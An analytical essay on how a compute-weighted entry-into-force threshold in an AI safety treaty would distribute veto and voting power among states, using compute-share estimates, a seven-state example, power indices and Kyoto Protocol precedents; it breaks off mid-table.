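# Veto power and pivotal ratifiers when an AI treaty's entry into force depends on shares of compute

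## Entry-into-force thresholds and where AI compute is

By signing a treaty, a government records that it accepts the text and intends to ratify it, but it is not yet bound. Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound, given after any approval its own law requires, such as a vote in parliament. The treaty becomes binding on the states that have ratified it when it enters into force, and a clause in the text sets when that happens. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START, a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, in 1991, but it did not enter into force until 1994.

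Negotiators can put almost any condition in a treaty's entry-into-force clause. If they set none, the default under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is that the treaty enters into force once every state that negotiated it has consented to be bound. That works well enough for two or three parties, but with a hundred, a single reluctant government could hold up all the others, so large treaties nearly always set a lower threshold.

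The simplest lower bar is a headcount condition, under which a set number of states must ratify, whatever their size. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 required 65. Hungary's ratification in October 1996 was the sixty-fifth and started a 180-day countdown to entry into force. The convention was then on course to take effect without the United States or Russia, which had by far the largest declared stockpiles. The United States ratified four days before the convention took effect in April 1997, and Russia ratified that November.

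A weighted condition protects early joiners by requiring the ratifying states to hold together a stated percentage of whatever the treaty covers, such as merchant shipping or carbon dioxide emissions. A state that restrains its own industry while its biggest competitors carry on bears the full burden, gets little of the benefit, and may lose business to them. Under a weighted condition, its ratification does not bind it until enough of the states with large shares have also ratified, so governments can ratify early at little risk. However, the states with the largest shares gain control over whether the treaty takes effect, which gives them bargaining power.

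Some treaties require both a minimum number of ratifying states and a minimum share of a relevant quantity, as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change did with emissions. The share requirement ensures that the states that matter have joined, and the minimum number prevents a handful of them from bringing a "global" treaty into force on their own. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons instead required ratification by three named states (Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States) and any forty others.

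### Compute as a weight

Compute is the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so the states with the most compute are roughly those that could build the systems a safety treaty is meant to restrain.

A compute-weighted threshold is met when ratifying states together hold at least a stated percentage of world compute. The practical case for it is that compute can be measured. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, adopts a description of compute from earlier work on its governance as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable." Inspectors can find a data centre, exporters can refuse to ship chips, and statisticians can total the chips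 that arrived in each country. The other ingredients of AI would make much worse weights. Researchers cited in the review call model architectures and training algorithms "hard to quantify" and see no standard way to measure the amount and quality of training data.

A compute threshold would also help ensure that the treaty's parties control enough chips to put pressure on states outside it. The most detailed public draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, comes from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI. The draft would ban the largest training runs and set a presumption against selling AI chips to any state outside the treaty. That presumption only puts pressure on outsiders if the parties control most of the chips. If the treaty took effect among fifty states with two percent of world compute between them,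 it would restrict very little and would not stop outsiders from buying chips elsewhere.

Compute is only a proxy. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given model, which is why the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would revise their technical limits regularly. A state's share of the world's chips also measures only its capacity at one moment, not how recklessly anyone there uses those chips.

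### Who has it

The best current estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), puts 72 percent of the AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate comes largely from customs records. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimate, explains that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Taiwan's trade data therefore show where most of the chips went.

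Weighting ratifications by where chips end up gives a lot of weight to buyers and almost none to the places that make the chips, such as Taiwan. Yet the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It site would need monitors in chip factories as well as data centres.

China's share depends heavily on the unit. By number of chips it is 18 percent, 何 reports, which is higher than its share of compute because China relies more on weaker models, partly as a result of export controls. Writing "AI chips" instead of "compute" in the treaty would nearly double China's weight. Performance measures are also open to dispute. The draft treaty defines the H100-equivalent by 16-bit arithmetic, or by a score that adjusts for precision, while Epoch AI uses a chip's highest 8-bit speed and notes that a chip's real usefulness depends on the job. This matters particularly for China because, according to Epoch AI's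 *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of Chinese compute on rated performance, which may not match what the chips do in practice.

The date on which shares are measured also matters. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, uses figures read off Epoch AI's chart to put the United States' share of new compute at roughly 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. A treaty that fixed its weights at the end of 2024 would give the United States about ten percentage points less than one that fixed them in mid-2026.

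All other countries share the remaining 18 percent, and figures for individual countries are scarce and unreliable. A Hindi-language explainer from the Indian news outlet ABP Live (2026) gives India 1.6 percent of world compute but does not name the source of the estimate. An older Epoch AI dataset of GPU clusters (large groups of linked AI chips) showed Germany, Japan and France in marginal roles in May 2025. It also lists planned campuses of a gigawatt or more in Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia, India, France and South Korea. If even half of these are built, the ranking behind China could look quite different by 2030, though the dataset flags many of the entries as very rough guesses based on announced power capacity.

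That cluster dataset gave the United States about three quarters of world performance and China 15 percent. It differs from the October estimate because it counts known clusters at one date, before the American surge of 2026, and because a country's share depends on what its companies disclose. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who use Epoch AI's data on AI clusters, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. Even so, the dataset gives China 1.5 times the share that the customs method does, which is a good reason not to trust either figure to the nearest percentage point.

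Compute can also be counted by owner. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This share is close to 72 percent only by coincidence. It includes the five companies' chips wherever they are located, in Malaysia as well as Virginia, and omits all other American owners. It also does not measure who uses the chips, since Epoch AI notes that most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they train on.

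Smuggling mainly adds uncertainty to China's share. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China in breach of US export controls through 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world stock and roughly a third of China's. The paper simulates the total from evidence of chips leaving legal supply chains and evidence of resale inside China, and most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling goes undetected. Its rounded figures roughly imply a world stock of 22 million H100-equivalents, of which China's legal and domestically made chips account for about 1.2 million. Adding the smuggled chips gives China just under 7 percent of the world total at the low end of the interval and about 13 percent at the high end.

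Epoch AI's summary does not make clear whether the 10 percent figure it published in October includes smuggled chips. Official trade records will not settle this, because they contradict each other. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded 0.6 billion dollars of exports.

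Chinese companies also rent compute abroad, which is generally legal and which the smuggling estimate leaves out. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that data centres in other countries, three quarters of them in Southeast Asia, would supply about 24 percent of China's total compute by the end of the year. The institute says this is hard to measure. If Epoch AI's 10 percent covers only chips on Chinese soil, adding the rented compute would raise China's share to about 13 percent. A count by location would credit the rented chips to Malaysia and its neighbours.

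The US share of AI compute exceeds 70 percent in every recent count by location or ownership, and no plausible correction for smuggling or rental brings it close to half. China's share is much less certain, with any figure from 7 to 15 percent defensible depending on the counting rule. The shares of smaller holders are even less certain.

### What the draft treaties provide

The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It site mentions entry into force in three of its fifteen articles, mostly as the starting point for deadlines, but sets no condition for it. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, the treaty would enter into force only once every state that negotiated it had consented to be bound. The missing condition is probably an oversight, since the draft's writers say they are not well versed in international law and offer the text only as an illustration.

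The draft also gives compute no weight in the agency it creates. Each party has one vote in the agency's conference, and each member has one vote on its executive council of fifteen, which reserves five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Amendments to the main text need the acceptance of every party.

A compute-weighted threshold would be awkward to administer because it requires data that parties would not have to report until after the treaty takes effect. Under the draft, they have 120 days from that date to give the agency a register of all their chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, with location, type and serial numbers. Drafters would therefore have to agree on a table of shares during negotiations, using outside estimates like those above, or appoint somebody to calculate the shares before any inspector has a right of access.

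Other proposals use "compute threshold" to mean a limit on the computation used to train one model, above which rules apply. Such a limit determines which models a treaty covers, not whether the treaty is in force, as a compute-weighted threshold does. Scholefield and colleagues list suggested limits from 10^21 operations, in the global compute cap treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed in 2023, up to 10^25, from the campaign group PauseAI. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review their limit. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would also require audits above a compute threshold, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. They call it a conditional treaty, and the condition concerns when development must stop.

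The compute-weighted threshold is best treated as a design idea. Its absence from one draft treaty doesn't prove that no one has ever written such a rule, but there is no established text to examine, so its effects have to be worked out from countries' shares of compute.

### The seven-state example

A small set of round numbers is easier to use for that purpose than the real distribution, most of which nobody has published in a reliable form.

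| Party | Share of world compute (percent) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| China | 10 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| European Union, as one party | 6 | Invented for illustration |
| Four other states | 3 each | Invented for illustration |

Only the first two figures are estimates. The other five are made up to bring the total to 100, and they represent more than 150 countries as five parties. If India's reported share of 1.6 percent is roughly right, 3 percent is high for most single states. Results that depend only on the American share of 72 percent and the remaining 28 percent hold however that 28 percent is divided. Real numbers could change any result that depends on which small state joins last.

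## When one state's compute share becomes a veto

Suppose a treaty can enter into force only if the states that ratify it together hold at least q percent of world compute. A state with w percent is a veto state if the other states' combined share, 100 − w, is less than q, because they cannot reach the threshold without it. A state is self-sufficient if w is at least q, because its own ratification meets the compute condition. At a threshold of 60 percent, for example, a state with 45 percent has a veto, because the others hold only 55 percent, but it is not self-sufficient.

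Each state therefore has two cut-offs. In the seven-state example they are:

| Party | Share (percent) | Self-sufficient at thresholds up to | Veto at thresholds above |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 72 | 28 |
| China | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| European Union | 6 | 6 | 94 |
| Each of the four others | 3 | 3 | 97 |

These figures assume that the clause asks for "at least" the stated percentage. If it asked for "more than 72 percent", the United States would need another state to ratify as well. With a threshold above 97 percent, the total falls short if even one of the smallest states stays out. As *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* (2008) points out, a weighted rule with so high a quota works like a rule of unanimity, which is the Vienna Convention's default.

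At thresholds above 28 and up to 72, the United States passes both tests. Freixas and Kurz (2014), in *The golden number and Fibonacci sequences in the design of voting structures*, use the weighted-voting term "passer" for a player who can win alone and "dictator" for a passer who also has a veto. All other players are then "null", meaning that their votes never change the result. The paper's real-world example of a null voter is Luxembourg in the early European Economic Community. From 1958 to 1973, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, and a proposal needed twelve. The other five members' votes always added up to an even number, never eleven, so Luxembourg's vote never decided the result. In the seven-state example, China, the EU and the four smaller states are likewise null at thresholds of 50 and 67.

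With a quota of 28 or below, no state has a veto, and with a quota of 10 or below, the United States and China could each bring the treaty into force without the other. Turna and Wormleighton (2026), in *A toric approach to social choice theory*, allow for several independent dictators of this kind. They add that theorists commonly set the quota at half the total weight or more, so that a minority of the weight cannot carry a decision against the majority.

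### What a higher threshold changes

The United States has a veto whether the threshold is 80 or 50 percent of compute, and would have one even at 30 percent, so the veto does not depend on an ambitious threshold. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 percent removes every other state's influence over the compute condition.

At 50 or 67 percent, the condition is met if and only if the United States ratifies. Drafters could name the United States instead, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty named three states whose ratification it required, and avoid having to agree on how to count chips. A percentage would give a different result only if the treaty updated the shares and the American share fell.

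Being able to meet the threshold alone also has a drawback for the United States. A 67 percent threshold protects every early joiner except the United States, because American ratification would bring the treaty into force at once, even if China had not joined. An American government that wanted China in first would have to delay its own ratification. Requiring a minimum number of ratifying states as well might delay entry into force, but forty states with hardly any chips could meet that requirement. With an 80 percent threshold, the United States could ratify early and would not be bound until states with another 8 percentage points of compute had joined.

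The next table shows how the other parties begin to matter as the threshold rises. The last column assumes that the United States has ratified and lists the smallest groups that could still stop the treaty from entering into force.

| Threshold | What the United States needs besides itself | Smallest groups that can block without it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or 67 | Nothing | None |
| 75 | Any one other party | All six others together |
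| 80 | China; or the EU and one 3 percent state; or three 3 percent states | China, the EU and two 3 percent states; or China and all four 3 percent states |
| 85 | China and any one other party; or the EU and three 3 percent states | China and the EU; or China and two 3 percent states; or the EU and all four 3 percent states |
| 91 | China, with either the EU and one 3 percent state or three 3 percent states | China alone; or the EU and two 3 percent states; or all four 3 percent states |

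The same tendency appears when the weights are random. In *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019), the largest player's average voting power is far above its average weight when the quota is just over half. That power falls steadily as the quota rises, until all players have equal power under unanimity. With three players, the second-largest player's average power peaks at a quota of about 87 percent. This fits China's position here, which improves as the threshold approaches 90 percent.

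How much the smaller holders gain at thresholds between 72 and 90 percent is open to dispute. The nucleolus is a way to divide a joint gain that keeps the largest complaint of any group as small as possible. *The power of the largest player* (2018) notes that it splits the whole gain equally among the veto players and gives the rest nothing. At 80 percent, the United States would get everything, because it can replace any partner, including China, with others. Above 90 percent, China would get half, although it has only a seventh of the American compute. The nucleolus probably gives the others too little at 80 percent, since it leaves out the possibility that they agree to hold out together. Still, a state that the United States can replace should not expect much in return for joining.

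### Who can block at 80 percent

To stop a treaty with an 80 percent threshold, the states that refuse to ratify must hold more than 20 points between them. The United States holds several times that and can block the treaty alone. The other six parties hold 28 points, so a blocking group without the United States can leave out less than 8. It must therefore include China, which holds 10. China, the EU and two of the smaller states hold 22 points and can block, but with only one smaller state they hold 19 and cannot. If the EU also ratifies, China needs all four smaller states to block.

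The EU and the four smaller states hold a combined 18 percent of compute, too little to block the treaty without China. The United States and China together hold 82 percent, so they can meet the 80 percent threshold on their own. At that threshold, China can do a good deal to bring the treaty into force but can block it only with at least three partners.

Some writers use "blocking" more narrowly than this. *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) defines a blocking coalition as one that cannot win but can stop the players outside it from winning. The United States meets that definition at a threshold of 80 percent but not at 67 percent, where it can win alone.

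The veto test describes the position before any state has decided. Each refusal then uses up part of the 20 points that the treaty can lose and still enter into force, so a state without a veto at the start can acquire one. Suppose the United States ratifies and China refuses, which leaves 10 points. If the EU also refuses, that falls to 4, and if one of the smaller states follows, to 1. Each of the remaining three smaller states, still with only 3 percent of world compute, now holds a veto as complete as the American one. At any stage, an undecided state has a veto if its share is larger than what the treaty can still lose.

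An 80 percent threshold would also let the treaty enter into force without China, since the United States, the EU and one smaller state together reach 81 percent. According to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a post that presents the conditional treaty of Scholefield and colleagues, the parties would need to include both the United States and China for the treaty to be effective. A compute-weighted threshold can guarantee this only above 90 percent, where the EU or any two of the smaller states could also block entry into force. Naming the United States and China in the clause would make both necessary without giving anyone else a veto.

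### How wrong the shares could be

Small errors in the shares often make no difference. Turna and Wormleighton treat two weighted systems as equivalent if every combination of yes and no votes has the same result in both. In the old European Economic Community, giving France 4.1 votes instead of 4 would change no results. Raising the quota above 12 by any amount would, because the three largest members had exactly 12 votes together and could no longer pass a proposal alone. Luxembourg's vote, which previously made no difference, would then be enough to complete their majority. An error matters only when it moves some group's total across the threshold, so the totals close to the threshold are the ones that need checking.

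The United States is far from losing its veto. With a 67 percent threshold, it keeps the veto until its share of compute falls to 33 percent, a drop of 39 points. Even if it stopped adding chips, the rest of the world would have to increase its compute more than fivefold to push the American share that low. With an 80 percent threshold, the share would have to fall further, to 20 percent.

The United States' ability to meet the threshold alone is much more fragile. At 67 percent, it would lose that ability if its share fell by just over five points. That would take only about a quarter more compute in the rest of the world if American compute stayed the same, but the United States accounted for 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026. On Banyan Hill's figures, though, weights fixed at the end of 2024 would give the United States a share of about 62 percent. It would then have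 needed about five more points, which China or the EU could have supplied. A two-thirds threshold would therefore give the United States full control over the treaty's entry into force on the 2026 figures, but not on those from two years earlier.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also reports different shares based on the number of large clusters, 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. With these shares, the United States has a veto at thresholds above 25 percent and can bring the treaty into force alone at thresholds up to 75 percent. China's veto begins above 85 percent instead of 90. At an 80 percent threshold, the United States needs 5 more points, which either China or the rest of the world, with 10, could provide. A blocking group without the United States would still need China, plus states holding more than 5 of the rest of the world's 10 points.

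The two sets of shares lead to much the same conclusions at thresholds of 50, 67 and 80 percent, but not at 75 percent. At that threshold, the United States needs one partner if its share is 72 percent and none if its share is 75 percent, so a three-point disagreement between datasets would determine whether any other state's ratification was needed. Drafters who want the rest of the world to have a say should stay well away from thresholds near 75 percent, and 80 percent is closer to that range than it looks if the American share is heading towards 78.

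China's role at 80 percent also depends on a thin margin, because the United States and China together pass the threshold by only 2 points. If China's true share is 7 percent, near the bottom of the defensible range, and the American share stays at 72, their combined 79 percent falls short. Everyone else then holds 21 percent, enough to block without China. The conclusion that every blocking group without the United States must include China is therefore much weaker than the conclusion that the United States has a veto.

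The choice of unit could push China's share the other way. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, uses the H20 to show the limits of counting in H100-equivalents. Nvidia designed this chip for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. It has little arithmetic capacity but high memory bandwidth, so it is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models for users. China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, which count as only some 224,000 H100-equivalents.

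If a treaty rated each H20 as equal to an H100, China would gain nearly 1.3 million H100 equivalents. With a world stock of roughly 22 million, that would raise its share from 10 to about 15 percent and lower the American share to about 68 percent. The real shift would be smaller, because the change of unit would also raise the rating of memory-rich chips in other countries. China would still have good reason to argue for such a unit, since each point of share it gains lowers the entry-into-force threshold at which it acquires a veto.

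Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of compute at around 15 percent in 2031, Europe's at 5 percent and that of the rest of the world outside the United States at 11 percent. That leaves the United States with about 69 percent, so it could still meet a 67 percent threshold alone, but by only two points. The Chinese figure is an assumption that the forecast shares with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so it should not carry much weight. Still, the forecast suggests that after several years of other countries catching up, the United States would keep its veto but might no longer be able to meet a 67 percent threshold alone.

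### Separate EU members and blocs

The example treats the EU as one party. Counting its members separately does not change the American and Chinese cut-offs, because each state's two tests depend only on its own share. The EU's veto above 94 disappears, and with 27 members sharing 6 points, few would have much individual influence.

Counting EU members separately makes it easier to assemble a group that meets the threshold. If the threshold is 80 percent, the United States and two of the smaller states are just short, with 78 percent. They need either the whole EU or a third small state if the EU ratifies only as a bloc, but if its members ratify one by one, those with a third of the EU's compute are enough. Blocking also becomes easier, because China and three of the smaller states, with 19 percent, would need only a few European governments to refuse with them. The clause would have to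 specify which method applies and prevent the same chips from being counted for both the EU and a member such as France.

When states commit to act together, the two tests apply to their combined share. Game theorists call such groups a priori unions, as in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025). If the EU and the four smaller states formed a bloc, its 18 percent share would give it a veto at thresholds above 82 percent, compared with 90 percent for China alone. A bloc of China and one smaller state would have a veto above 87 percent. The six parties other than the United States could together block the treaty only at thresholds above 72 percent, because at or below that level the United States could bring it into force alone.

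A bloc keeps its veto only while its members stay together. With an 80 percent threshold, the six-party bloc loses its veto if members with a combined 8 percentage points of compute share leave. China's departure alone would be enough, while two or three of the other members would have to leave to have the same effect. The United States could therefore end the bloc's veto by making a deal with China.

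It could also build a bloc of its own. The United States, the EU and one of the smaller states together hold 81 points. If those three have agreed to ratify together, they meet an 80 percent threshold, and no other state, including China, can block the treaty or demand concessions for joining. If the threshold were above 81 percent, they would need one more partner, and above 90 percent that partner would have to be China.

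## Power indices at thresholds of 50, 67 and 80 percent

The veto test only separates states that can block the treaty alone from those that cannot. At a threshold of 80 percent, neither China nor a state with 3 percent of compute can block it alone, although the treaty is clearly harder to bring into force without China. Power indices measure such differences by counting how often a state's decision changes the result. A state's power by this measure can be very different from what its share of compute suggests.

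*On the Power Distribution among the Parties of the UNFCCC*, Le Tensorer and Merlin's study of ratification rules for climate treaties, opens with the example of a company whose three shareholders decide by majority. If A holds 51 percent, B 1 percent and C 48 percent, A decides everything, and C has no more power than B despite owning nearly half the company. If A then loses two percentage points, one to B and one to C, the holdings become 49, 2 and 49 percent. No shareholder now has a majority alone, but any two do together, so all three have equal power.

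The United States can meet thresholds of 50 and 67 percent alone, as A can in the first case. At 80 percent it needs a partner, as A does in the second case, but its potential partners cannot reach the threshold without it, whereas B and C can reach theirs without A.

### How the indices count

With n states there are 2^n possible combinations of ratifiers, because each state either ratifies or does not. A combination succeeds if it meets the treaty's condition. A state is critical to a successful combination if the combination would fail without it. If ω is the number of successful combinations and s is the number to which a particular state is critical, the main measures are:

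| Measure | Formula | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Penrose measure | s / 2^(n−1) | The chance that the state's decision settles the result, if all others decide by coin toss |
| Banzhaf index | s / (sum of s over all states) | The state's part of all critical positions |
| Coleman's power to prevent action | s / ω | The share of successful combinations that would fail if the state left |
| Coleman's power to initiate action | s / (2^n − ω) | The share of failing combinations that would succeed if the state joined |
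| Shapley-Shubik index | sum of k!(n−k−1)! / n! | The share of all orders of joining in which the state reaches the threshold |

The sum in the last row covers every set of states that fails on its own but succeeds when the state in question joins. If the set has k states, they can join before that state in k! orders, and the remaining n−k−1 states can join after it in (n−k−1)! orders.

Lionel Penrose proposed the first of these measures in 1946, starting from how often a voter gets its way. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, apply his method to the early European Economic Community, whose six members could vote in 64 different ways. France was on the winning side in 42 of them, Belgium in 38 and Luxembourg in 32. Luxembourg was a null voter, meaning its vote could never change the result, so it got its way half the time by luck. Doubling a country's success rate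 and subtracting one removes the luck and gives the chance that its vote was decisive. That chance was 5/16 for France, 3/16 for Belgium and zero for Luxembourg.

Few people noticed Penrose's paper. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented much of it in 1965 while arguing against weighted voting in state and local legislatures. He cared about the ratio of one legislator's power to another's, and his followers later scaled the numbers to add up to 1, producing the Banzhaf index. The sociologist James Coleman developed his two measures in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, which appeared first as Coleman (1968) and then in a book in 1971. He also measured the power of the whole group to act, which is the share of all combinations that succeed, or ω / 2^n. On that measure, he found that the UN Security Council's original rules left it nearly unable to act,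 and that adding members made this worse.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published their index in 1954. Using game theory, they treated a vote as a game in which the winners divide a fixed prize, and the index estimates each player's expected share. Penrose, Banzhaf and Coleman instead measured influence over whether a proposal passes, regardless of who gains from it. Felsenthal and Machover trace decades of confusion in the field to writers who treated these two ideas of power as one.

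Scaling the Banzhaf index to 100 percent can also hide changes in a voter's power between voting rules. In a committee of three, each member is decisive with probability one half under majority rule and one quarter under unanimity, but the Banzhaf index is one third in both cases. Felsenthal and Machover (2004) point out in *Voting Power Measurement* that the index gives each voter's share of a total that changes with the rule, so a higher figure under a new rule does not mean that the voter has gained influence. They include their own earlier work among the studies that made this mistake. The Banzhaf index can be used to compare China with the EU at one threshold, but comparing China at two thresholds requires the Penrose measure or Coleman's.

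### Calculating the seven-state example

Seven states can form 128 combinations, 64 of which include the United States. At a threshold of 50 or 67 percent, those 64 succeed and the rest fail. The United States is therefore critical to every success, and no other state is critical to any. It has 100 percent of the power on both the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices, and its power to prevent action and its power to initiate it are both 1. Every other state scores zero on all four measures.

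At 80 percent, the United States still has to be in every successful combination, but it now needs another 8 points. The six other parties can form 64 groups, counting the empty one, and 12 of these hold less than 8 points:

- no state at all (one group)
- the EU alone (one group)
- one of the 3 percent states alone (four groups)
- two of the 3 percent states (six groups)

The other 52 groups are large enough, so there are 52 successful combinations, and the United States is critical to all of them.

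China's 10 points are always enough to reach the threshold, so it is critical to each of the 12 groups that fall short without it. The EU is critical only if China is absent and either one or two of the 3 percent states have joined. With none of them, the EU brings the total to only 78, and with three of them, the total is already 81 without the EU. There are four ways to choose one small state and six ways to choose two, so the EU has 10 critical positions. A 3 percent state is also critical only if China is absent. In addition, either the EU must be the only other partner, which gives one case, or the EU must be absent and exactly two of the other three small states must have joined, which gives three. Each small state therefore has four critical positions.

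The critical positions total 52 + 12 + 10 + 4 × 4 = 90, and each state's Banzhaf index is its number of critical positions divided by 90.

| Party | Share of compute (percent) | Critical positions | Banzhaf index (percent) | Shapley-Shubik index (percent) | Power to prevent action | Power to initiate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 52 | 57.8 | 68.1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| China | 10 | 12 | 13.3 | 11.4 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
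| European Union | 6 | 10 | 11.1 | 8.1 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Each of the four others | 3 | 4 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

For the Shapley-Shubik index, the seven parties can join in 7! = 5,040 orders. China is pivotal if it joins after the United States while the total is still short of the threshold. This happens when the parties that joined before China are the United States alone (120 orders), the United States and one other party (5 × 48 = 240 orders), or the United States and two small states (6 × 36 = 216 orders). The total is 576 orders, or 11.4 percent. The same method gives the EU 408 orders and each small state 156. In the remaining 3,432, the United States is pivotal, because the parties that joined before it already hold at least 8 points.

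The EU's power index is close to China's even though China has two thirds more compute. China's extra four points help only when no small state has joined. Once one or two have, adding the EU reaches the threshold just as adding China would.

The United States holds 72 percent of compute but 57.8 percent of power on the Banzhaf index, even though the treaty cannot enter into force without it. Neither index shows a veto directly. Only Coleman's power to prevent action does, because it equals 1 for a state with a veto and less than 1 for every other state. The value of 1 doesn't depend on how likely each combination of ratifiers is, whereas every value below 1 does.

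Felsenthal and Machover express the Penrose measure in money. Suppose somebody will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and knows the voting rule but nothing about the voters. Controlling one voter's decision is worth up to £1 million times that voter's Penrose measure. At 80 percent, the American decision would be worth £812,500, China's £187,500, the EU's £156,250 and a small state's £62,500. At 67 percent, the American decision would be worth £1 million and the others nothing.

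### Adding a headcount of four

Suppose the treaty also requires at least four of the seven parties to ratify. The three thresholds then produce the same game, in which the treaty enters into force if and only if the United States and at least three others ratify. The United States meets the compute condition alone at 50 and 67 percent. At 80 percent it needs three others, and any three are enough, because even three small states bring the total to 81 percent. Without the United States, the other six hold only 28 percent combined, which is below all three thresholds.

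The United States is critical in 42 coalitions, those it forms with at least three of the other six parties (20 with three, 15 with four, six with five and one with all six). Each other party is critical only when the United States and exactly two of the remaining five have joined, which happens in 10 ways. The total number of critical positions is 42 + 6 × 10 = 102.

| Party | Banzhaf index at 50 or 67 percent, no headcount | Banzhaf index at 80 percent, no headcount | Banzhaf index at all three thresholds, headcount of four |
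|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 57.8 | 41.2 |
| China | 0 | 13.3 | 9.8 |
| European Union | 0 | 11.1 | 9.8 |
| Each of the four others | 0 | 4.4 | 9.8 |

At 50 and 67 percent, the other parties' power comes entirely from the headcount, which counts each party equally regardless of compute, so they share that power equally. On the Shapley-Shubik index, the United States has 57.1 percent and each other party has 7.1 percent. The United States keeps its veto, and each other party has a power to prevent action of 0.24.

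When a headcount is added to an 80 percent threshold, the EU's Banzhaf index falls from 11.1 to 9.8, but its chance of being decisive doesn't change, because it has 10 critical positions both before and after. China does lose influence, dropping from 12 critical positions to 10, while each small state gains, rising from 4 to 10. The headcount therefore helps the small holders at the expense of both large ones.

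The result at 80 percent depends on the invented 3 percent shares and holds by only one percentage point of compute. If the small states held 2 percent each, the United States and three of them would together hold only 78 percent, and the compute condition would matter again. At 50 and 67 percent, the result holds however the 28 percent of compute outside the United States is divided.

Modelling only seven parties also makes the headcount look more demanding than it would be in practice, and a headcount spreads power only if it is hard to meet. Take 190 states, a 67 percent compute threshold and a headcount of 40. If states decided by coin toss, about 95 would ratify and the number would practically never fall below 40, so only the United States would have a noticeable chance of being decisive. The Shapley-Shubik index gives the others more power. The United States is pivotal if it joins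 fortieth or later, which it does in 151 of 190 positions, or 79 percent of orders. The other 189 states share the remaining 21 percent, about a tenth of a percent each.

### What the indices gave for emissions thresholds

The Kyoto Protocol's entry-into-force clause required ratification by 55 states, including enough of the industrialised countries listed in Annex I to account for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States announced that it would withdraw its support, Wagner and Höhne (2001) calculated each party's Banzhaf index in *Influence of national governments for or against the entry into force*. The United States had more power than its share of emissions suggested, and every other Annex I party had less than its share suggested.

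Le Tensorer and Merlin give the United States 50.8 percent of the power on 35.0 percent of emissions, and Russia 9.2 percent of the power on 16.6 percent of emissions. Russia's ratio of power to emissions, 0.56, is the lowest in their table. Japan has 6.5 percent of the power on 7.8 percent of emissions, a ratio of about 0.83, which is also typical of the smaller countries. They leave out the requirement that 55 states ratify because enough states had ratified quickly, many of them developing countries with no emission limits to meet.

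Their figure for the United States is close to the 57.8 percent in the seven-state example. However, the other Annex I countries held 65 percent of emissions, so they could meet the Kyoto threshold without the United States. The other parties in the example hold 28 percent of compute, which is too little to meet any of the three thresholds.

Some of the emissions data behind these figures are wrong. The official table for the clause, in the UNFCCC's *Decisions Adopted by the Conference of the Parties* (1997), lists 169,514 gigagrams of carbon dioxide for the Czech Republic, but Le Tensorer and Merlin use 16,399. They also use 15,963 instead of 167,600 for the Netherlands, 4,442 instead of 43,600 for Switzerland, and 1,275 instead of 11,343 for Luxembourg. All four entries are about ten times too low, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point, and the power figures for those countries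 are too low by a similar factor.

Le Tensorer and Merlin also include Ukraine, with 4.9 percent of emissions, as well as Lithuania, Croatia and Slovenia. None of the four appears in the official table, which covers the 34 parties that had submitted their first national reports by 11 December 1997. In that table, the United States has 36.1 percent and Russia 17.4, each about a point higher than in the study. The main finding probably holds, since the two largest shares barely change, but the study's decimals are not reliable.

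The same study also uses 1995 data to model a future treaty that counts emissions from all countries. The United States has the largest share, at only 19.2 percent, and China has 14.0 percent.

| Threshold (percent) | US Banzhaf index | US power to prevent action | China's Banzhaf index | China's power to prevent action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 22.7 | 0.90 | 13.7 | 0.54 |
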